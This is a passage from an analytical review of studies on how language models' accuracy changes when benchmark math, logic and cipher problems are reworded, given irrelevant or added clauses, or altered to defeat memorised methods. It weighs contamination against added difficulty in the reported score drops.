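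But one result is hard to explain by arithmetic. When Długosz and colleagues merely reworded the solutions to the eight worked examples in the prompt, Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 87.0% to 73.0% on the original questions and from 79.4% to 72.8% on the variants, which shrank the gap from 7.6 points to 0.2. We would expect this if the model's advantage on the originals depended on a familiar format, which would be closer to contamination than to trouble with large numbers.

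For the small models of 2024, a loss of about 5 points is a reasonable estimate, with larger numbers in the variants and familiarity with the original questions both contributing. An average loss of that size can still change a ranking if some models lose much more than others. On the original questions in the new run, Phi-2 ranked first of four models with 60%, ahead of Llama 3 8B (55%), a Mistral 7B model (52%) and Gemma 7B (48%). On the variants it ranked last with 39.7%, behind Gemma 7B (47.7%), Llama 3 8B (47.4%) and the Mistral model (45.3%).

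### Competition problems

The reported losses are much larger on harder mathematics. Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, rewrote problems from MATH as small programs that can generate the same problem with new values. According to the news report *Researchers identify a reasoning gap in large AI models* in The Decoder, they had converted 41.2% of the benchmark and generated three sets of new problems. The models that did well on the fixed problems lost between 58% and 80% of their score on the new ones. These are percentages of the original score, so a model that solved 50% of the fixed problems and lost 60% of its score would solve 20% of the new ones. Srivastava and colleagues expected better prompts to reduce the losses.

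*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati et al., 2025) has 522 original problems from the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, and a program that changes the numbers, variable names and wording of problems. All twenty models tested scored lower on the altered problems. The best model's score fell from 42% to 22%, a drop much too large to be explained by slightly longer calculations.

Memorising answers raises a model's score most when it can solve few of the problems otherwise, which helps to explain why the losses are so much bigger than on GSM8K. If the best model could solve 22% of Putnam problems without memorised answers, memorising about 26% of the answers could have raised its score to 42%, assuming 78% of those answers were to problems it couldn't otherwise solve (0.26 × 0.78 ≈ 0.20). Harder problems also need more steps, so small errors have more chances to compound. The Decoder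 reports that the gap on MATH was larger for harder problems, which fits both explanations.

### The Alice problem

An average over 100 templates can hide one template that a model almost never solves. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) reports such a template, and it needs hardly any arithmetic. As The Decoder gives it, Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

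Most models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, solved the problem only occasionally or not at all. Their results also varied with the values of *N* and *M* and the order in which the text mentioned the siblings. Nezhurina and colleagues tested the models on control problems of a similar form and concluded that difficulty reading the text or the numbers did not cause the failures. Arithmetic is also an unlikely cause, since the problem only requires adding one.

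A later paper on the same problem, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (2026), extends the finding to reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini, whose success still varied a lot between versions of the problem. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers also chose the problem because models have trouble with it, so the results can't be used to estimate how much worse a model would do on word problems in general. They do show that a model can have a high average score and still do very poorly on one simple type of question. A user whose work consists mainly of that type couldn't tell this from the benchmark score.

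### Newer open-weight models

*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, June 2026) reported that newer models have the same weakness. Its method generates variants automatically. A language model turns a problem's solution into a formula, and a program checks that the formula gives the stored answer. The language model then proposes new numbers, and the program recomputes the answer. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, 72 in all. The variant changes this to 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May, 36 in all. Barker and colleagues deliberately avoided large numbers, so harder arithmetic is a weaker explanation for their results than for GSM-Symbolic's.

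The reported losses on GSM8K were 25.8 points for Gemma 4, 19.4 for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and 12.2 for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On two collections of shorter and more regular problems, no model lost more than 3.4 points, as one would expect if errors compound over steps.

However, Barker and colleagues overstate the GSM8K losses because they measured them from a starting point of 100%. They made variants only of problems that GPT-OSS had solved, and the other two models had not necessarily solved all of these. GPT-OSS solved 1,885 of the 2,000 original problems and Gemma 4 solved 1,627. Up to 115 of Gemma 4's successes could have been on problems that GPT-OSS missed, so Gemma 4 solved between 1,512 and 1,627 of the 1,885, or 80% to 86%. It scored 74.2% on the variants. If the 732 problems that passed all the checks are typical of the 1,885, Gemma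 4's real loss was between 6 and 12 points. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1 gives a loss of between 1 and 7 points.

Even for GPT-OSS, 100% is too high a starting point, because some of its correct answers would have been lucky and it would probably miss a few of the same problems on a second attempt. It averaged 94.25% over all 2,000 problems, so a fair starting point for the selected ones is between 94% and 100%. It scored 87.8% on the variants, a drop of about 6 to 12 points.

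Some of the remaining loss may not be due to the models' arithmetic either. Barker and colleagues checked the variants mostly with a program, so a few may be faulty. They also warn that their software may have cut off long answers or failed to read them. That seems likely, because Gemma 4 solved only 81.4% of the original problems, while the much older Gemma 2 27B solved 89.7% of the GSM8K test set when Mirzadeh and colleagues evaluated it.

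Neither Barker and colleagues nor Długosz and colleagues tested closed frontier models. The best evidence on those models is still from 2024, when GPT-4o's score fell by 0.1 points on GSM-Symbolic, o1-mini's rose by 1.5 and o1-preview's fell by 3.3, all within the margin of error for 100 questions. Changing the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems probably lowers a late-2026 frontier model's accuracy very little, and even less if the model can run code. The drop could be larger on problems with dozens of steps, since even a model with 99.9% accuracy per step would make a mistake in about one in twenty 50-step solutions.

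## What happens when a clause is added or the solution has to change?

Changing the names and numbers in a problem doesn't change how to solve it. The requests people make at work often differ from benchmark problems in more important ways. They include irrelevant details, an extra condition, or a small difference that makes the usual method wrong. Losses on such problems are also part of A1 − A2, but they are harder to interpret because the change may have made the problem more difficult or its correct answer less clear.

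### Irrelevant sentences

GSM8K problems rarely contain information that the solver doesn't need. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models depend on its absence by adding one irrelevant sentence just before the question in 100 of the problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence gives the age of Claire's father twenty years ago as a multiple of Jessica's, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

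The team generated the sentences from templates so that it could vary the topic, the people mentioned and the size of the numbers. This produced 58,052 altered problems, known as GSM-IC, and the team tested models on a sample of 4,000. OpenAI's Codex, a model of that period, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was about something else. In another problem, Maria uses a bar of soap every two months at $8 a bar, so a year's supply costs $48. After a sentence was added about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months, Codex answered $96 with one style of prompt and $960 with another.

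The fall from 95.0% to 72.4% overstates the loss of accuracy because Shi and colleagues, like Barker and colleagues, altered only problems that a model had already solved. With the same prompt, Codex solved only 60.3% of a broader set of GSM8K problems. But the on-topic and off-topic versions are based on the same 100 problems, so this selection can't explain the 17.6-point gap between them.

Codex solved every tested version of only 6 of the 100 problems. This is a strict standard, since each problem had about 40 versions in the sample. A model with an independent 97% chance of solving each version would meet that standard on about 30% of problems.

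Simple remedies recovered part of the loss. Telling Codex in the prompt that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy on the altered problems from 72.4% to 77.8%. Including a worked example with an irrelevant sentence raised it to 76.8%. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%, and at least one of the 20 was correct for 99.7% of the problems. Users can apply all of these remedies, so the loss in practice may be smaller than the loss measured without them.

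### The kiwi problem

Mirzadeh and colleagues made a harder version of this test, called GSM-NoOp, by adding to their templates a clause that seems to matter but requires no operation. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". A small kiwi is still a kiwi, so the total is

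44 + 58 + 2 × 44 = 190.

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. All 25 models did worse on questions like this. The weakest had few points to lose, and Gemma 2B fell only from 8.2% to 4.7%. Among the models that had solved at least 70% of the questions without the clause, OpenAI's lost the least:

| Model | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause as well | Loss |
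|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 points |
| Gemma2-27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 points |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 points |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 points |

The often-quoted drop of more than 65% is Phi-3-mini's. It is measured in percentage points from the model's score on GSM8K, which was slightly higher than its score on the templates.

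Worked examples, which had helped Codex, mostly did not help here. Mirzadeh and colleagues first showed the models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause, so a model only had to repeat the method with new numbers. The scores of the main models in this experiment hardly changed. They then showed the models eight other GSM-NoOp questions whose solutions did not use the extra clause. Llama3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. A few models that were weaker on ordinary GSM8K questions improved a lot with the eight versions of the same question, which Mirzadeh and colleagues note but do not explain.

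Not all the errors can be excused as reasonable readings of the question. Someone who reads that five kiwis were small may wonder why the question mentions it and conclude that they don't count. But another question asks what Liam should pay now for 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19, given that prices were 10% cheaper last year. The answer is $291. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off every price and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid a year earlier.

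### Which clauses are really irrelevant?

A replication in March 2026 measured how much of the GSM-NoOp drop came from ambiguous clauses. Apple never released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the replicators used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a new clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, guided by three examples from the original paper. This gave 945 usable questions. They then used GPT-5.5 to classify each clause, and it labelled only 117 as truly irrelevant.

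One of the 117 mentions a 15% discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, in a question about a smaller order. One of the rejected clauses says that three baskets by a basketball player, Qasim, "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". A solver who changes Qasim's total because of this clause is arguably right, even though the new total doesn't match the answer key.

On the full set of 945 questions, the drop was almost the same as in the original experiment. On the 117 that passed the audit, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the replicators used the version from August 2024, so progress since then can't explain why its loss of about 32 points disappeared.

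The replication has weaknesses too. Apple's own clauses may have been less ambiguous than the new ones, and a similar drop on both sets doesn't prove that they are alike. The audit may also have made the test too easy, because GPT-5.5 could have labelled clauses as ambiguous because they were tempting, and the test is meant to include tempting clauses. For example, it rejected a remark that the same bags held 8 kilograms each last season, which a careful reader would ignore.

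Claude Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses and kept 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. Their agreement was poor (κ = 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But if κ refers to the decision to keep or reject a clause, the percentages imply that Opus also kept about 100 of the 117 clauses GPT-5.5 kept, so the two models disagreed mainly about how strict to be. The losses were indistinguishable from zero on Opus's larger set as well.

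There could still be a real effect, because the number of questions is small. For a model that solves 95% of 117 questions, the score has a standard error of 2 points, so a true loss of 4 points could easily go unnoticed. With Opus's set of about 340 questions, the loss that could go unnoticed falls to a little over 2 points, or somewhat more because many questions share a template.

Most of GPT-4o's loss on GSM-NoOp therefore probably came from clauses that a reasonable person might act on. In terms of the five success rates, that part of the loss is due to the grader, which accepts only one reading of an unclear question. A user might still be unhappy with the model's answer. Someone who mentions in passing that some of the stock is damaged may or may not want it counted, and a model that picks a reading without saying so will sometimes pick the wrong one.

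Weaker models can lose accuracy even when the added material is irrelevant. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, started from the same 100 questions as GSM-Symbolic and inserted sentences that a language model had checked for irrelevance. Accuracy, weighted towards the most heavily altered questions, went from 98.0% to 96.6% for o4-mini and from 94.3% to 94.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fell from 89.3% to 68.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Phi4-mini, the weakest of the four, went from 72.3% to 72.9%, so low ability alone doesn't explain the distraction.

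*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoided ambiguity by building each question from a graph of quantities, which gave exact control over what was irrelevant. Models still made more errors when irrelevant context was added, both in choosing the steps and in the arithmetic. Training on questions with strong distractors reduced the errors, including on kinds of question not in the training set. The language of the question may also matter. *GSM-Plus-BN* (Paul, Karim and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in Bengali in which irrelevant statements lowered the scores of small standard models by up to 41 points and those of small reasoning models by 14 to 20.

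### One more condition

An added clause can also be relevant. One GSM-Symbolic question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is 6 + 25 = $31. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote a version with one more clause, in which the price falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes:

10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30 = $24.

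A further version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the price down to $18. They extended other templates in the same way, and named the two sets GSM-P1 and GSM-P2. The scores were:

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | One more clause (P1) | Two more clauses (P2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% |
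| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues observed that accuracy falls faster with each added clause, and took this as support for their view that models match patterns. But longer problems are harder for any solver, and compounding errors over more steps would also lower the scores.

The phone call example gives a rough estimate of how much of the drop in scores compounding errors could explain. The original version takes about four operations, the P1 version about seven, and the P2 version about nine, counting the check for the discount. If accuracy per step stayed constant, GPT-4o's score on the original templates would imply 91% on P1 and 89% on P2, close to its actual 93.9% and 88.0%. The same calculation gives 71% and 64% for Phi-3.5-mini, which scored 64.8% and 44.8%. The extra steps alone could therefore account for GPT-4o's drop, but only part of Phi-3.5-mini's.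 This comparison is approximate because the other templates may add more or fewer steps than this one.

A training experiment is better evidence that small models have trouble with added conditions. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 questions that each had one extra clause. The questions were made from 50 templates that were not in the test. The model became slightly better at test questions with one extra clause but slightly worse at those with two.

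The difference between models was much smaller on the easy questions. GPT-4o led GPT-4o-mini by 3.2 points on GSM-Symbolic and by 15.6 points on P2. A buyer with complicated pricing rules to apply who looked only at the GSM-Symbolic scores would have underestimated how much the larger model was worth.

### When the familiar method stops working

Some small edits to a problem make its original solution method fail. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues recruited 12 doctoral students to rewrite 279 of the hardest problems from MATH. They wrote a simple version of each problem that the original method still solves and a hard version that needs a different method. Both versions stay close to the original wording but have new answers.

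In one of the originals, ten people sit at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that three chosen at random are in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. A consecutive group has the second presenter in the middle a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of the others, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

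All 18 models did much worse on the hard versions. Five of them show the pattern:

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

These models lost at most 6 points on the simple versions, far less than Srivastava and colleagues had reported for earlier models when the numbers in MATH problems changed. Huang and colleagues see this as progress.

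The hard versions also need more advanced mathematics, so some of the drop would occur even in a model that had never seen the originals. Huang and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by reading 20 of each model's failures on hard versions of problems it could solve in an easier form. They attributed 40% of these failures for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a remembered method or assumption that no longer applied. o1-mini failed 21.5% of all the hard versions, and 40% of those failures would account for about 8.6 percentage points, a little over half of its drop from the original problems. With only 20 cases, the true share could be about 20% to 60%, or 4 to 13 points.

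Some of these failures look more like careless reading than a wrong method. One original problem asks for all integers that satisfy an equation, and its hard version asks for the smallest integer that satisfies a similar one. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but listed two solutions, 10 and 13, instead of answering 10.

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, much as an office worker might give a model last year's report as a guide to this year's. This helped nearly every model on the simple versions. On the hard versions, it helped the large closed models correct 24% to 40% of their earlier errors but also caused them to fail many problems they had solved without it. Most models gained less than 5 points overall.

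The models had no access to tools, because a short program could have solved many of the problems by trying every possibility. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent that can run code would perform, since it might do well on the hard versions that way without knowing the better method.

### Altered puzzles

When an altered problem is also more difficult, a lower score could come from the added difficulty or from models relying on the original they remember. Researchers can rule out the first explanation by making the altered problem easier. A classic riddle has a cowboy ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, from *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that every model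 did much better on 97 well-known puzzles than on versions made trivial in this way. Greater difficulty can't explain that gap, and the natural explanation is that the models answered the puzzle they remembered.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed numbers. Its benchmark, RoR-Bench, pairs 158 short text problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary-school level, with altered versions. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.1% on the originals to 29.9% on the altered problems, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. The average drop across all the models was 52 percentage points.

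A model might reasonably treat "opposite directions" as a typing error, since few people ask when two cars driving apart will meet. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction that the problem was correct as written and should be taken literally. This raised o1's score to 41.0%, but the average model gained only about 5 points. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, and Yan and colleagues found that models' responses now included quibbles over ordinary wording, such as what it means for a game to be fair.

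Showing the nine main models five other altered problems with their answers raised their scores by an average of 10 points. Warnings therefore help, but most of the loss remains. RoR-Bench has no results from people, who also fall for trick questions, so it can't show how much worse the models do than people.

These losses don't show how much performance would drop on ordinary work. Yan and colleagues deliberately chose originals that the models could already solve, most of them classics from books and homework. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports the same kind of error in eleven models, but it also starts from well-known puzzles, 25 in all. Few tasks at work are near-copies of famous problems. The risk is greatest when a task follows a standard form except in one place, such as a routine contract with one unusual term, and none of these benchmarks tests a case like that.

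### None of the other answers

One study made a similar change to medical exam questions. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether that was now the right choice, and 68 questions passed. The results were:

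| Model | Original | Altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 points |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons about the medicine should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical facts are the same. But a solver can answer the original question by choosing the best option without being sure that it is ideal, while the altered question requires being sure that every remaining option is wrong. The 32 questions that failed the clinician's check suggest that this can be a close call even for an expert. No doctors took the altered test, so nobody knows how much their scores would also have fallen.

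Comparing the models is more useful because they all faced the same change. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered 63 of the 68 original questions correctly, but on the altered questions DeepSeek-R1 got 57 right and Gemini got 40. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models in the table trained to reason at length, had the smallest drops in score. On RoR-Bench's altered problems, however, reasoning models scored hardly better than the others.

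### Problems with no answer

Sometimes the added clause makes a problem impossible, and the correct response is to point this out. In an invented example, a baker has 10 loaves and sells 12. RoR-Bench contains 32 text problems with no solution, and none of the nine main models recognised more than 15% of them as unsolvable. Giving the models one solved example and an instruction to read the problem literally raised GPT-4.5's recognition rate from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 3% to 11%.

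Golsefid found a similar weakness in a test that distinguished several kinds of unanswerable question. When a question left out essential information, the four models detected the problem 92% to 95% of the time. When a question rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini detected it only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise tended to do the arithmetic. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have made the models less likely to flag problems, but they still flagged missing information under the same prompt.

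Contradictions seem to matter more than rewording on competition mathematics as well. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest whose organisers rewrite olympiad problems in seven ways and record which rewrites make a model fail. Across eight systems, an added contradiction was decisive in 43% of cases, while surface changes such as typing errors were decisive in 10% or less. These figures come from only seven problems.

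Ishraq and colleagues also ran a larger test on two small open-weight models, using 164 competition problems that people had confirmed to be contradictory. None of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B's 274 answers pointed out the contradiction, and 44% gave the answer to the original problem. Qwen3.5-4B reached its 16,000-token limit in 79% of its attempts without declining to answer. The contest permits up to 100,000 tokens, so the model might have detected some of the contradictions with a higher limit.

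### Evidence on closed models from 2026

These experiments have mostly tested the newest closed models on changes that don't affect the solution. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 transformations, many of which distort or encode the text, to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Some open-weight models scored zero on the most distorted problems, while GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. These losses, and the 0 to 2 points that Claude Opus 4.6 lost to clearly irrelevant clauses, suggest that frontier models in late 2026 lose little when a user's request is untidy or contains unnecessary details.

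No comparable evidence supports an estimate for problems where the familiar method fails or no answer exists. The closed models in those tests date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since replaced them several times. The large losses may have shrunk, as they did for changed numbers in MATH problems. But o4-mini, the strongest model that Golsefid tested, handled impossible premises as badly as GPT-4o-mini did, so higher accuracy on ordinary problems does not guarantee that a newer model has overcome this weakness.

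## How do models do on rarer and longer logic and planning tasks?

Most altered benchmark problems still resemble problems that are common in models' training data. Real-world work also includes tasks that hardly anyone writes about online, such as decoding one company's part numbers, and tasks with hundreds of steps where one mistake ruins the result. Rarity and length can each add to A1 − A2, but their effects are hard to separate because long worked solutions are also rare on the web.

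### Why rare text should be harder

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that training a language model to predict internet text affects how it performs every other task. They expected a model to do better when the task is common, when the correct output is probable text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is. They expected this even for tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability should be irrelevant.

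Their argument uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

In decoding, the first factor measures how well a candidate message fits the coded text, and the second measures how likely that message is as ordinary English. A perfect decoder would set the first factor to zero for every wrong message, so the second would never matter. But a model's estimates are imperfect. Suppose it estimates that the right message fits the code ten times better than a wrong one, but that the wrong one is fifty times more likely as English. Multiplying the two factors then gives the wrong message a score five times higher. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should make the errors this calculation would produce, not that models carry out the calculation.

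They tested the idea on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". They took 100 sentences from a news site, swapped in unlikely words to make a less probable set, and then shuffled the words in those sentences to make a very improbable set. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the improbable ones. With 100 sentences in each set, the standard errors are about 5 and 3 points, so chance can't explain the difference.

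GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the shift used. A shift of 13, which online forums use to hide spoilers, is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the common cipher but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" from the rare one. The wrong answer is fluent English, which is consistent with the argument. In arithmetic, GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

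These scores are a poor guide to how well GPT-4 could have done. McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for answers without written reasoning, because they wanted to compare common and rare cases under the same conditions. They say that a harder task is not necessarily impossible.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues kept the procedure of a familiar task but changed one of its conventions. For example, addition in base 9 works as it does in base 10, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. So 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over.

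GPT-4 solved all 1,000 two-digit addition problems in base 10 but only 23.4% in base 9. It did better in base 8 (82.3%) and base 16 (63.0%), which programmers use, than in base 11 (38.4%). Bases 9 and 11 are closer to 10, so how common a base is seems to matter more than how similar it is to base 10. Misunderstanding the instructions explains little of the drop, because GPT-4 correctly named the next number 90% of the time in a separate base-9 test.

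Telling the model to think step by step reduced the gap in addition but did not close it. These are some of GPT-4's results with that instruction:

| Task | Change | Usual rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predicting a Python program's output | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
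| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Placing objects by compass direction | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% |

The chess questions have two possible answers, so 53.6% is hardly better than guessing.

Some of the loss may come from added difficulty. Wu and colleagues note that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and they did not test people. But slightly longer sums can hardly explain a 60-point gap. With 16 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 10, which cut the gap to 11.5 points. A user with an unusual convention could probably have recovered much of the loss by adding solved examples too.

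On most of the tasks, the models that did best under the usual rule also did best under the changed one. Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks remain useful, at least for ranking models. The compass task was an exception, because scores on the ordinary version did not predict which model would do better on the changed one. Google's PaLM-2 scored 84% with the usual compass, 14 points behind GPT-4, but 91% with the compass turned 180 degrees, 82 points ahead of GPT-4.

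### What changed with reasoning models

A year after the first cipher experiments, McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave some of their tasks to o1-preview (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024). Rare versions of a task were no longer a serious obstacle. The model was 100% accurate at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% accurate at the much rarer task of forming them from the second letters.

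Two scores near 100% could hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1-preview sorted the words more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse order. On the ciphers, the model handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the message was a probable sentence, but did better with the common shift of 13 when the message was improbable. It also wrote much longer reasoning for the rare ciphers and acronyms, even where its accuracy was the same. A user would pay for that extra text, which the benchmark score doesn't measure.

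o1-preview still did worse when the correct answer was improbable. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. At work, the same weakness could lead a model to replace a correct but odd-looking answer, such as a serial number or a misspelt surname, with something more plausible. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting the system run Python code, which shifts a letter by 12 places as reliably as by 13.

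Models since GPT-4 have solved far harder ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode a Napoleonic letter from 1809 in six hours. The letter had gone undeciphered for more than 200 years, so the model can't have memorised the solution. But a wartime letter is ordinary prose, and a preference for probable text helps a model decode ordinary prose. This success therefore doesn't test whether models can find improbable answers.

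Rarity still affected performance in 2026, though the evidence comes from other kinds of task. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models can recognise grammatical sentences as the words get rarer. On one set of passive sentences, the average accuracy of six models on yes-or-no questions fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with the rarest. On sentences with causative verbs, a score based on the probabilities models assign to the sentences rose from 73.8% with common words to 84.2% with rarer ones, then fell to 74.1% with the rarest. Rare words therefore don't lower performance uniformly, and some may make the test sentences themselves less clear. *CreativityBench* (2026), which asks agents to find new uses for everyday objects, found that nearly all models did worse when the use they needed was uncommon. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) also lists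 unfamiliar topics as a source of error, but it draws largely on studies of older models.

### Knights and knaves

Logic puzzles offer a cleaner test of memorisation because a program can produce as many new ones as researchers need. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. For example, Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. If Ben were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight, and her claim that he is a knave would also be true. That is impossible, so Ben is a knave and Ann, who said so, is a knight.

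In general, a solution for *N* people must make this formula true:

(*B*₁ ⇔ *S*₁) ∧ (*B*₂ ⇔ *S*₂) ∧ … ∧ (*B*ₙ ⇔ *S*ₙ), with *n* = *N*.

Here *B*ᵢ means that person *i* is a knight, *S*ᵢ is what that person said, and ⇔ means both are true or both are false. A small edit can reverse the answer. If Ben instead says that at least one of them is a knave, his statement is true, so he is the knight and Ann is the knave.

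Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used such edits to define a memorisation score:

LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR).

Acc is the share of puzzles that the model solves, and CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those that it still solves after a small change to the puzzle. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but still solves only 40 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5. A low score is a good sign only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing also scores zero.

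Inconsistency alone can also raise this measure. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving any puzzle, old or new, would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 without having memorised anything. The sign of memorisation is therefore a higher score on puzzles from the model's training data than on new ones.

Xie and colleagues trained two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on up to 1,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles of each size. Memorisation scores were generally higher on the training puzzles than on new ones, and reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. Changes to the logic caused more failures than changes to the wording. The models did worst when the puzzle swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth. Their accuracy fell to nearly zero, probably because they still treated knights as honest.

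But the same training also made the models better at puzzles they had not seen, including puzzles with more or fewer people than those in the training set. This happened even when the training data contained answers without working. Memorisation and ability grew together, so a model that has memorised part of a test may still be able to solve new problems, though its score on the memorised part is too high.

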